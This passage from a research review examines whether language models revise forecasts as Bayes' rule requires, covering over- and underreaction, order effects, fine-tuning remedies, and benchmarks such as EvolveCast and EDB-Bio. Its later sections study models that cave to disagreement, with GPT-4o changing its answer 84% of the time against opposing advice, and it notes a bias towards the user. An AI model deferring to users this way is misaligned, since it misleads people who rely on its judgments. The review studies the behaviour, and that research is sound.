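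The researchers compared predicted and actual changes in log-odds across 6,460 combinations. They call the correlation between the two the *Bayesian coherence coefficient*. It rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. But every model updated too little. Plotting actual changes against predicted ones should give a slope of 1, but the slopes for the main models in each family were between 0.30 and 0.48. With a slope of 0.48, evidence that should move a forecast from 40% to 80% would move it only to 61%.

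Part of this shortfall may come from the method. Any noise in the predicted updates flattens the slope, and these predictions depend on the probability of an exact phrase, which changes with its wording as well as its meaning. For the Qwen model, the actual updates were spread about 65% as widely as the predicted ones, which suggests a smaller shortfall than the slope does. The researchers suspect the shortfall is linked to how improbable their evidence phrases were.

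These models had only learned to predict text. Samanta and colleagues tested models from some of the same families after the further training that turns them into chatbots, and they cite evidence that such training makes models overconfident. Overconfidence could be one reason their larger models overshot, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

### When forgetting is right

A model can also move too far because it gives too little weight to what it saw earlier. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, tested whether this describes three families of small models. In their formula, old evidence loses some of its weight each time a new observation arrives. For coin flips that start from equally likely biases, the forecast becomes

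$$\frac{1+\sum_i \gamma^{\,t-i}x_i}{2+\sum_i \gamma^{\,t-i}},$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if flip $i$ was heads and 0 if it was tails. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is 1 for a perfect memory. If it is 0.9, a flip from ten flips ago has about a third of its original weight, and all the past flips together never count for more than ten new ones.

Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the coin can change. The table shows typical forecasts after 100 flips.

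| Coin | True chance of heads now | Forecast with perfect memory | Forecast with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% heads throughout | 0.75 | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| 75% heads for 50 flips, then 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Discounting older flips gives a far better forecast if the coin's bias changes, but if the bias stays the same, the discounted forecast keeps fluctuating. One more tail would lower it by about six points, however many flips had come before, while a forecast that weights all flips equally would fall by less than one point.

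Outside the laboratory, the value of older evidence also depends on whether the thing being judged can change. A poll from January is weaker evidence about a November election than one from October, because voters change their minds. The date a fingerprint was found doesn't affect its value in identifying a burglar, because who committed the burglary doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues asked the models to predict rolls of a loaded die and draws from a bell curve. After 50 of the 100 observations, the die began to favour another face and the centre of the curve moved from 2 to −2. A discount factor below 1 fitted every model best, meaning that older observations counted for less in its predictions. Their weight fell faster in the chatbot versions than in the versions without chatbot training. Some discounting was correct because both processes had changed, so the result can't show that the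 models discount too much. Showing that would require the same test without the change.

### The same evidence in a different order

If the hidden fact can't change, the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, because likelihood ratios give the same product in any order. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed language models a few points on a hidden curve and asked them to predict the rest. The models' final predictions depended on which point came first, unlike those of a standard statistical method. Their confidence also tended to fall and then recover as points arrived, although each new point could only rule out possible curves. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so the results may not apply when they can reason first.

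In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models including larger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in three rounds and decided after each whether to convict. They convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. The researchers think the models stuck to early impressions.

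The evidence for that is suggestive at best. Only the third round allows a fair comparison, because by then the models had seen the same evidence in both orders. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases with one order and 22% with the other, but the evidence it had seen so far was different in each order. The researchers also point to a sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence followed strong evidence, but a perfectly rational judge might do the same if the later evidence favoured the defendant.

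### A forecasting game

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the open model Qwen3-32B a forecasting game that economists had designed for people. Each number in a series equals the previous one multiplied by a fixed *persistence*, plus a random shock that is typically about 20. The best forecast is the latest number multiplied by the persistence. If the latest number is 30, the best forecast is 0 at a persistence of 0, 18 at 0.6 and 30 at 1.

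The model saw 40 past numbers and forecast the next two, then saw one more number and forecast again. It therefore forecast most numbers twice, which let the researchers check whether its revisions predicted its errors. The slope relating errors to revisions was negative at all six levels of persistence, which usually indicates overreaction. It ran from −0.46 at a persistence of 0 to −0.26 at 1. People playing the original game showed the same pattern, with the strongest overreaction where the numbers were least persistent. A forecaster who revised about 35% too far every time would have a slope of −0.26.

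As in other uses of this test, random errors in the forecasts could produce much the same pattern. At a persistence of 0, there is never a reason to revise, so random errors alone would give −0.5. At a persistence of 1, random errors with a standard deviation of about 15 would give −0.26. The researchers set the model to give its most probable answer, which rules out most random variation, but the model could still have responded to meaningless details in the numbers. The result is good evidence that the forecasts moved too much, but not that the model gave too much weight to real news.

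Instructions helped little. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left the slopes almost unchanged. Explaining the bias and telling the model to avoid it changed the slope from −0.26 to −0.15 at a persistence of 1, but only from −0.46 to −0.44 at a persistence of 0.

### Training models to update

*Fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked much better. Gao and colleagues used about 30,000 rounds of the game, with the mathematically correct forecast as the target. On new series, the slopes were between −0.07 and −0.03, and none was clearly different from zero.

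They also trained the model to predict monthly stock returns from the previous twelve months. Nobody knows the correct forecast for a stock, so the target was the return that followed. An extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 0.39 points before training and lowered it by 0.12 points after training. The change of direction fits the tendency of stock returns to reverse in the short term, but it doesn't show that 0.12 is the right amount.

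*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) compares two ways of training a model to revise its predictions. The model recommends one of three flights, is told which one the traveller preferred, and tries again with three new flights, for five rounds. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the traveller's priorities stay the same throughout. Without training, models often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*. One version of the model was trained on the flights that travellers preferred, and the other on the recommendations of a program that followed Bayes' rule, including its wrong guesses.

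Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the one trained on the true answers agreed 69% of the time. The untrained model did little better than the one-in-three rate of guessing. The program's guesses worked better as training data even though some were wrong, probably because they always followed from the evidence the model had seen so far, while the traveller's early choices couldn't be predicted from it.

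Measuring agreement with the program favours a model trained on the program's answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated what information about the traveller was present in each model's internal activity, and calculated the best flight from that. This barely improved agreement for the model with the Bayesian teacher, from 84% to 86%, but raised it from 69% to 78% for the other model, which therefore had information about the traveller that it didn't use. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no clear difference to either model's agreement with the program, so sensitivity to order does not seem to be inevitable.

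How far such training transfers is less clear. Qiu concludes that models can carry the skill into new domains, but Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only flights. Gao and colleagues trained separately for the number game and for stocks, so their success with both doesn't show that learning one helps with the other. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to follow various mathematical rules for revising beliefs, some rational and some not. The average error fell by about a quarter on more extreme versions of those rules than the models had seen. When the models trained on only one family of rules, the gains on other rules varied widely. One model's error fell from 0.26 to 0.18, while another's hardly changed.

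Better probabilities don't guarantee better decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on artificial data, hail forecasts and clinical notes. Training it to state accurate probabilities improved those probabilities, but its decisions improved much less when the researchers asked for them in a separate conversation. Training it to make good decisions improved its decisions but only slightly improved its probabilities.

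### What this says about current frontier models

Most of these experiments used small open models, and many did not let them reason before answering. A model that can write out its working or run a short program only has to recognise that the coin problem has a formula. The size of the errors in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how large frontier models' errors would be.

Sun and colleagues tested several newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each problem, they showed the model a table of past cases and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new one. They also asked for a decision under nine sets of penalties. When the cases had at most one feature, these three models made no errors that carried a penalty if they could reason first. With five features, Gemini and Claude made some, mostly because their probabilities were wrong.

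Some of those errors may have been reasonable, because the prompt didn't say that the correct answer depended only on how many features a case had. The errors shrank when the researchers let each feature matter separately. Reasoning made a large difference. Without it, GPT-5.5 chose the action that fitted a given probability only 87 to 90% of the time.

This is encouraging evidence about calculation, but it is little evidence about revision, because the models saw all the data at once instead of updating a forecast as it arrived. The researchers averaged each model's probabilities over five orderings of the same data, which would hide both random variation and any effect of the order. Their main score also counts only errors that would change a decision at one of nine cutoffs between 10% and 90%, so it doesn't penalize a model for answering 41% when the right answer is 49%.

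Frontier models given time to reason can probably make simple textbook updates correctly. Better arithmetic would not by itself remove a bias towards the user, although that bias was smaller in the larger models. The strength of the evidence is also much easier to work out in these problems than in real news, such as a resignation or a failed drug trial.

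## Language models tested on real news and scientific findings

Nobody can calculate exactly how far a resignation or a laboratory result should move a forecast, so researchers have tested models on real evidence by using a human crowd or later results as the reference. In the two most detailed tests, Yuan and colleagues concluded that models react too little to news, while Igoe and colleagues concluded that they react too much to biological findings. The evidence for overreaction is stronger, but differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement.

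### News items and a human crowd

EvolveCast, a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, matches 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with news items, for a total of 1,613 pairs. For each pair, a model forecast the question twice, once with the date the question opened and no news, and once with the date of the news item and a short excerpt from it. The researchers compared the difference between the two forecasts with the change in the crowd's forecast. They checked 20 pairs by hand and found the news relevant in 18.

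The tests covered six small open models. Three, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, came from DeepSeek's R1 series and had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The other three were matching models without that training.

The main measure sorts each change into "up", "down" or "still" and counts how often the model's category matches the crowd's. Random picks would agree with the crowd a third of the time. When the models stated probabilities, only the two larger reasoning models did better than that, and only slightly, at 35% and 34%. Their counterparts without reasoning training scored 26% and 22%.

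The reasoning models did better when the researchers asked directly whether the news should push the forecast up, down or neither way, instead of asking for probabilities. The 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with the crowd rose from 34% to 49%. The excerpts therefore contained usable information, and the models were better at judging its direction than at turning it into two comparable numbers. Part of the gain may have arisen because the two larger models strongly favoured "still" (neither way) when asked directly, and that answer matches the crowd's whenever the crowd hasn't moved.

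When the researchers supplied every news item since the question opened instead of just the latest one, agreement fell from 35% to 32% for one of the larger reasoning models and from 34% to 30% for the other, and barely changed for the smallest model. With the longer lists, the larger models more often changed their forecasts when the crowd had not changed its own. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also reports that recent news sometimes improves models' forecasts and sometimes makes them worse, partly because models give too much weight to rumours and to the most recent events.

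### Whether those models really underreacted

Yuan and colleagues describe the updates as "often conservative or inconsistent". Their results support "inconsistent" much better than "conservative".

The change in a model's forecast typically differed from the change in the crowd's by 15 or 16 percentage points, but that difference can come from moving too little or too much. The models' forecasts were also further from the crowd's after the news than before it. That would happen if the crowd's forecasts moved and the models' didn't, or if the models' moved for no good reason while the crowd's stayed the same.

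A larger problem is that the two changes rest on different evidence. The crowd's change covers the whole period since the question opened, while the main test showed the model one recent item. If the crowd had moved from 30% to 70% over three months of news, a model shown only last week's article would be right to move less. Giving the model all the items should have reduced this problem, but agreement didn't improve, so missing news can't be the only reason for the poor results. The full list was still a small part of what the forecasters could have read, though, and these models handled long lists badly.

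The answer scale also distorts the results, because models answered from 1 to 10 and couldn't show a change of a few percentage points. Changes below a minimum size counted as "still". If that minimum was small, a model that sensibly stayed at 6 while the crowd moved from 62% to 64% would have counted as disagreeing with the crowd.

The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probability $P$ before comparing it with the model's:

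$$h=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(2P)}}.$$

This formula leaves 50% unchanged but turns 40% into 42%, 80% into 66% and 100% into 73%. A rise from 40% to 80% in the crowd's forecast therefore counts as 24 points instead of 40, and a model that made the same move would appear to have overreacted. In this range, the rescaling makes underreaction look smaller, so it can't be the source of any underreaction found. The paper also defines $P$ as the crowd's probability for the correct outcome, whereas the model's figure is its probability of "yes". Unless the researchers aligned the two, the crowd's changes would have been compared in the wrong direction on every question that resolved No.

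The crowd may have revised its forecasts too slowly, as averages of economic forecasts tend to do. If so, a model that revised less than the crowd fell even further short of the right revision than it seems.

The models tested were weak, which limits what can be concluded from these results. In one version of the test, the prompt included the crowd's current forecast. A model could have done well by repeating that forecast, rounded to the nearest point on the scale, but the models did not measurably improve. GPT-4.5, by contrast, copied the market prices it saw on ForecastBench almost perfectly.

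Yuan and colleagues suggest that what a model learned in training outweighs a short piece of news in the prompt. That can't be true of small models in general, because Lu found in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) that forecasters built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters changed their predictions a lot in response to single articles.

There is some evidence that larger models are cautious too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that models given news sources mostly made less extreme forecasts than the market, and that Claude Sonnet 4 was especially reluctant to state very high probabilities. This finding is about how extreme the forecasts were rather than how they changed, but a forecaster who avoids probabilities near 0 or 1 will also move too little when decisive news arrives.

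### Biological findings revealed one at a time

Igoe and colleagues released EDB-Bio in October 2026. It contains 96,000 biological hypotheses for training models and 6,000 more for testing them. Each hypothesis is about whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells, whether cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant is linked to a human trait. An experiment or study has already tested each hypothesis. The model does not see the result, which serves as the correct answer.

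The model receives up to 16 related and unrelated findings. In one example, the hypothesis is that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a colorectal cancer cell line. Two of the seven findings concern the same drug and gene in other cell lines, and in both the drug raised the gene's activity. The other five showed no clear effect. A model trained for the task gave the hypothesis a 20% chance, and the withheld experiment showed that the drug raised the gene's activity in the colorectal cancer cells too.

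To study revision, the researchers took 768 test hypotheses and asked each model for a probability with no findings, then with one, two, and so on up to 16. Each request was a separate prompt, so the model never saw its previous answer. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without reasoning. They also trained three versions of Qwen3 for the task, which they call *Ibis0*.

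Without special training, no model had a better Brier score than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.288 (lower is better). Both were fairly good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their probabilities were too low overall. Those low probabilities may have been reasonable, because the benchmark makes half of its hypotheses true, while only about 9% of the original drug measurements showed a significant effect. When the researchers used known answers to correct each model's general level of confidence, the scores improved to 0.200 and 0.206.

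### The slope of an update

A model that starts too low can still react correctly to each new finding, so Igoe and colleagues measured the size of its updates separately. They put updates that began at similar probabilities together and sorted them by size. They then checked how often the hypotheses in each group were true. If updates of about 6 decibans are the right size, the odds that the hypothesis is true should be 6 decibans higher after them than after updates close to zero. The *slope* summarises this comparison:

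$$\text{slope} \approx \frac{\text{change in log-odds that the outcomes justify}}{\text{change in log-odds that the model made}}.$$

A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average. A slope below 1 means they are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small. A model whose updates were always twice the right size would have a slope of 0.5. This is the log-odds version of the test economists use to check whether revisions predict errors.

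Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the original Qwen3 without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. If it moved from 50% to 91%, the outcomes justified a move to only about 57%. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Ibis0 that answers without reasoning first, and this was the only model whose margin of error included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol fell between the two.

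On average, every model raised its probability after supporting findings, lowered it after contrary ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. The models were less good at judging which findings were relevant. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave a lot of weight to general summaries of a drug's effects across the genome, which biologists had ranked below more specific measurements. The biologists' ranking could also be wrong, because nobody has an independent measure of how informative each type of finding is.

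The slopes probably exaggerate how much most of the models overreact. Each probability was a single answer from a model that may answer differently if asked again, and these random differences look like overreaction, as they do in the economists' test. The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero. These made up 68% of all updates for the best-performing Ibis0 version, so its slope of 0.89 describes only the findings that changed its answer and doesn't show whether others should have changed it too.

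### The most accurate model and the best updates

EDB-Bio mainly shows that accurate forecasts don't guarantee updates of the right size. The classifier version of Ibis0, which produces a number directly instead of writing a probability in text, had the best Brier score. Its slope was 0.41, so a move from 50% to 91% should have stopped at about 72%. This model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so random variation between answers can't explain its low slope, but the model could still have responded to irrelevant details.

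The table also includes two tests of consistency, both with an ideal score of zero. The order effect is how much further a strong finding moved the forecast when it came first than when it came later. The combination error is the gap between a model's response to two conflicting findings and the sum of its responses to each one alone.

| Model | Brier score | Slope | Order effect (decibans) | Combination error (decibans) |
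|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.13 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | Between 0.13 and 0.89 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | Between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | Between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | Between 0.41 and 0.89 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.89 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.41 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

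A model can have a good Brier score even if its updates are too large or too small, because it starts with useful knowledge. On the genetics questions, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it had seen any findings, and all 16 findings together added only five percentage points. Some of that knowledge could have come from the training data, which contained the withheld result for 53% of the genetics test questions, but removing those questions barely changed the scores. Oversized updates can also cancel out, so a forecast that rises too far after one finding and falls too far after the next may end up about right.

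For the order test, the researchers placed the same strong finding at four different positions in a list of ten. The classifier's prediction moved about one deciban further when the finding came first, roughly the difference between 50% and 56%. Claude Opus 5's prediction moved slightly further when the finding came later, but this effect was much smaller. GPT-5.6-Sol showed no clear effect. The results are reassuring for the two commercial models, at least when the other items in the list are neutral.

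For the combination test, the researchers took a supporting finding and created a second one with an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. They showed the model each finding alone and then both together. GPT-5.6-Sol was the most consistent, with an error of 0.26 decibans, compared with 7.54 for the original Qwen3 without reasoning.

Adding the two weights is correct only if the findings are independent. Two reports that give opposite results for the same drug, gene and cells might reasonably make someone doubt both, so an error of one or two decibans isn't necessarily irrational. An error of 7.54 decibans is harder to excuse, because it is enough to move a probability from 50% to 85%.

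### What the training changed

Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 models with *proper scoring rules*, which, like the Brier score, reward honest probabilities. The two versions that write out a probability received a reward based on the Brier score, and the classifier learned from a logarithmic score. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the Brier-based training improved the Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193 and the slope from 0.13 to 0.89, and reduced the combination error from 7.54 decibans to 0.94.

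The classifier shows that a proper scoring rule isn't enough on its own. Training scored each probability separately and never compared a model's answers before and after a finding, so a model could score well without learning to make updates of the right size. The classifier also produces its answer differently from the other versions, so the experiment can't show which part of the training caused the difference in results.

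Reasoning before answering did not make the trained model more accurate, although it had helped the original Qwen3. In both models, it reduced the extra weight given to a finding that came first by about half a deciban.

The training transferred only partly to new subjects. The researchers trained classifiers on two of the three kinds of hypothesis and tested them on the third. These classifiers kept 70% of the improvement in Brier score for drug effects, 46% for gene dependency and 26% for genetic associations. Most of the remaining improvement came from a better general level of confidence, and almost none came from a better ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones. Even the better level of confidence may transfer less well than these results suggest, because half of the hypotheses in each of the three subjects were true.

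### Choosing the next experiment

A scientist who knows how much each result would change a forecast can also choose experiments better. To test this, Igoe and colleagues hid the results of 16 experiments and compared methods for choosing which to reveal. They asked some models to pick the most informative experiment directly. For their own method, they used Ibis0 to estimate the probability given a hypothetical favourable result and a hypothetical unfavourable result for each experiment, then picked the experiment that would reduce uncertainty most on average.

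The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Models that picked an experiment directly achieved at most 0.062 bits, and random choice achieved 0.023. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick directly, so the gain came from the explicit calculation as much as from the training.

The comparison favours the researchers' method because they measured the reduction in uncertainty with the Ibis0 classifier, the same model that the method used to choose experiments. The classifier's updates are more than twice as large as they should be, so an experiment that causes an excessively large update will look especially informative. A fairer measure is how quickly the classifier's probability approached the true answer. By that measure, the method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but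 was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5.

### Why one study found too little and the other too much

Yuan and colleagues tested much smaller and older models, which may explain the difference, but neither study suggests that models simply go from underreaction to overreaction as they grow. In EvolveCast's direct questions about direction, the smallest model moved too readily, while the two larger ones favoured "still". In EDB-Bio, Qwen3 without reasoning overreacted more strongly than the more capable commercial models.

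The type of training doesn't explain the results either. The models that updated too little in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* had learned only to predict text, but the models in EvolveCast and EDB-Bio had further training.

The two studies may well disagree because their evidence differed. In EDB-Bio's questions about drugs, 88% of the findings were inconclusive, and more than a third concerned unrelated drugs and cells. EvolveCast selected news from times when forecasters were commenting on a question, which probably made strong evidence more common. In laboratory experiments, people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If models do the same, both studies could be right.

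The format may matter too, because EDB-Bio presents detailed measurements and EvolveCast presents article excerpts. The chemistry and biology study by Akke and colleagues gives this idea some support. They ran the same search for good designs with real chemical names, with generic labels and with unrelated words such as car brands. The models overreacted to a similar degree each time, so familiarity with the subject made little difference, while the results shown in the prompt strongly influenced the models throughout.

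The studies also measure different things: EvolveCast compares a model's total change since the question opened with the crowd's, while EDB-Bio compares each small step with the outcome. A model can take oversized steps in both directions and still end up too close to where it began, as Claude Opus 5 may have done. Its slope was below 1, but all 16 findings together moved it only 1.4 decibans towards the correct answer on average, like going from 50% to 58%. The same findings moved the classifier 3.7 decibans, like going from 50% to 70%.

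Random variation could produce both results without any overreaction. Suppose a finding warrants a move of two decibans, from 50% to either 61% or 39%. A model gives the finding half its proper weight and moves one deciban, but its new answer also contains a random error, typically of two decibans. Its slope would be about 0.4, as if its updates were two and a half times too large. Compared with a crowd that moved correctly, it would move in the wrong direction 31% of the time. The model would look inconsistent in EvolveCast and seem to overreact in EDB-Bio, even though it underreacted to the evidence.

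This can't explain the classifier's result, because the classifier has no such random variation. It is also unlikely to explain a slope as low as 0.13 unless there is a great deal of noise. EDB-Bio is therefore fairly good evidence that some models overreact to scientific findings, though the size of the bias remains uncertain for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. EvolveCast is good evidence that small models updated erratically on news, but weak evidence that they updated too little.

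### An experiment that could settle it

A single experiment could separate these explanations by testing the same models on both news about resolved forecasting questions and findings from EDB-Bio. The models would include EvolveCast's small models and current commercial ones. Each would answer every prompt ten times, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 10 and sometimes in percentages with one decimal place. For the news questions, the researchers would record the crowd's forecast just before and after each news item appeared, and calculate the slope against both the crowd's change and the outcome.

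| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different models | Small models react too little to both kinds of evidence, and large ones react too much to both |
| Different evidence | The same model reacts too little to news and too much to biological findings |
| Different reference standards | The same updates to news are smaller than the crowd's but larger than the outcomes justify |
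| Coarse answers | Underreaction shrinks when models answer in percentages |
| Random variation | Overreaction shrinks when the researchers average ten answers |

The experiment should vary the strength of the evidence within each subject, because otherwise a difference between news and biology might be due to one having stronger evidence. It should also include irrelevant articles, which should leave the forecast unchanged.

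The main difficulty would be getting enough questions. All the updates on one question share the same outcome, so EvolveCast's 1,613 pairs provide only 203 independent outcomes. A reliable slope for news would probably need thousands of questions, all resolved after the models' training ended so that the answers could not be in their training data.

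## Changes of mind without new evidence

When a forecaster has learned nothing new, nobody should be able to predict which way the forecast will move next. A language model's forecast can still move because the model reasons for longer, a user objects to the answer, or the result varies by chance between runs. There is strong evidence that many models change their answers when users object. The evidence that reasoning entrenches a model's first opinion is weaker because it depends on another model's interpretation of the text.

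An ideal Bayesian has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so further reasoning can't change its forecast. A real forecaster may remember a relevant fact while reasoning and revise for a good reason. But if thinking longer nearly always makes a forecaster more confident in their first impression, they could have stated that higher confidence at the start.

### Does reasoning entrench a first opinion?

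*Martingale Score* introduces a measure of this tendency, which it calls *belief entrenchment*. The researchers estimated a probability before and after each step of a model's reasoning, then fitted a straight line:

$$\text{change in belief} = a + M \times \text{starting belief} + \text{residual}.$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. The martingale property implies that it should be zero. If it is positive, beliefs that start high rise more (or fall less) than beliefs that start low. With a score of 0.037, a belief that starts at 80% gains about 2.2 points more in one step than a belief that starts at 20%.

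The main tests covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, judged opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models received no special instructions, a prompt to question their own opinion, or a prompt to argue only for it. Each model reasoned step by step (*chain of thought*) in some tests and debated a copy of itself in others.

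| Subject | Average score, step by step | Positive scores, step by step | Significantly positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Of the 54 step-by-step scores, 51 were positive. The three negative scores all came from models told to argue only for their existing opinion, an instruction that should have produced the strongest entrenchment. The reported average for paper review seems to have been calculated without the minus signs, because the 18 published scores average 0.057 with them. In forecasting, the prompts worked as expected, with an average score of 0.031 with no special instructions, 0.018 with the prompt to be self-critical and 0.062 with the one-sided prompt.

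Debate looks like a remedy in forecasting, though the estimates were imprecise. Of the 18 scores, 12 were negative and none differed significantly from zero, but one was −0.093, further from zero than any of the step-by-step scores in forecasting. In paper review, all 18 debate scores were positive.

### How the judge model affects the result

The probabilities in this study came from a second model, usually GPT-4o, rather than from the model being tested. The second model read the reasoning and filled in a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, starting with its opinion before it read any of the reasoning. The score therefore measures how the reasoning would change a reader's belief, which matters to users but may differ from how the tested model's own answer would have changed.

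For example, a model might have answered 80% if asked immediately. Its first paragraph gives only some of its reasons, so the judge estimates its belief at 75%, then raises the estimate to 80% five steps later, when the other reasons have appeared. The estimate's distance from 50% has grown by a fifth, equivalent to a score of 0.037 per step, although the model never changed its mind. Random misreadings by the judge can't explain the positive scores, because if the first estimate is too high by accident, later estimates tend to fall, which lowers the score.

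GPT-4o's readings had correlations of between 0.75 and 0.78 with those of three other models, and of 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. This shows that readers roughly agree about the text, but the early text may still not reveal everything the model would have said if asked.

The study also links entrenchment to poor accuracy. In forecasting, setups with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%, and setups with an entrenchment score around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. This is a correlation across setups. A one-sided prompt, for instance, can make a model both more entrenched and less accurate by causing it to leave out half the arguments. The researchers adjusted for the model, prompt, subject and method of reasoning, but they never changed entrenchment on its own. They acknowledge that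 they did not show the link for paper review, where acceptance decisions are a noisy standard. On average, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth, so models were not just using it to defend a first guess.

A more direct test would interrupt the reasoning after each step and ask the model itself for a probability. That number would still need careful interpretation, because Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. The results may also be out of date. Most leading models now have special training in extended reasoning, and DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six with such training, was significantly less prone to entrenchment.

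### Stubborn and easily swayed

A model can become more confident in an answer when it sees that it gave that answer earlier, even though its earlier answer is not new evidence about the world. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model chose, a second prompt gave it advice attributed to another language model. The advice agreed with the model's choice, disagreed or gave no answer, and the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% (pure guessing) to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser so they could choose its answer and accuracy freely.

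The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". A model has no memory of an answer that is missing from its prompt, so the researchers could compare the same model with and without knowledge of its earlier choice, which is impossible with people. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, adjusted to match how often the model was right.

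Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the first answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer. Psychologists call this tendency to stick with one's own decisions *choice-supportive bias*.

The same model reacted far too strongly to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Suppose a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.6 times as far, to 36%, it would switch.

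The table shows how far the models' final confidence in their first answer was above or below the ideal, in percentage points.

| What the second prompt contained | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first answer, no advice | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| First answer, no advice | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| No first answer, opposing advice | −30 | −34 | −31 |
| First answer and opposing advice | +9 | +1 | −25 |

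The table shows how one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. Seeing its own answer raises its confidence too much, and disagreement lowers it too much. In an ordinary conversation both effects occur at once, and the result depends on which is stronger. For Gemma 3 27B they almost cancelled, so it would have looked nearly perfect on average in a test of that situation alone. For GPT-4o disagreement had the stronger effect, and the model changed its answer 84% of the time even when it could see its earlier answer.

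Whether a model changes its answer also depends on its initial confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B usually switched if its confidence was below a threshold and usually kept its answer if it was above. The threshold was 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose opinion is worthless. A small difference in initial confidence could therefore make the model look very compliant on one question and unwilling to change its answer on the next.

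Gemma 3 12B favored a visible answer only when it was presented as the model's own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another language model, Gemma changed it 33% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31%). On a trivial question about which of two numbers was even, the model changed a visible answer 75% of the time if the researchers had swapped in the wrong one and 9% of the time if the answer was its own, so it was not just copying what it was shown.

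The models gave agreeing advice roughly its proper weight, which fits poorly with the idea that they simply favour whatever supports their first answer. However, when the first answer was visible, the model's confidence was already so high that the experiment couldn't show whether agreeing advice had too much influence. The models also had to choose between two options, which is a much cruder response than revising a probability.

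### When a user disagrees

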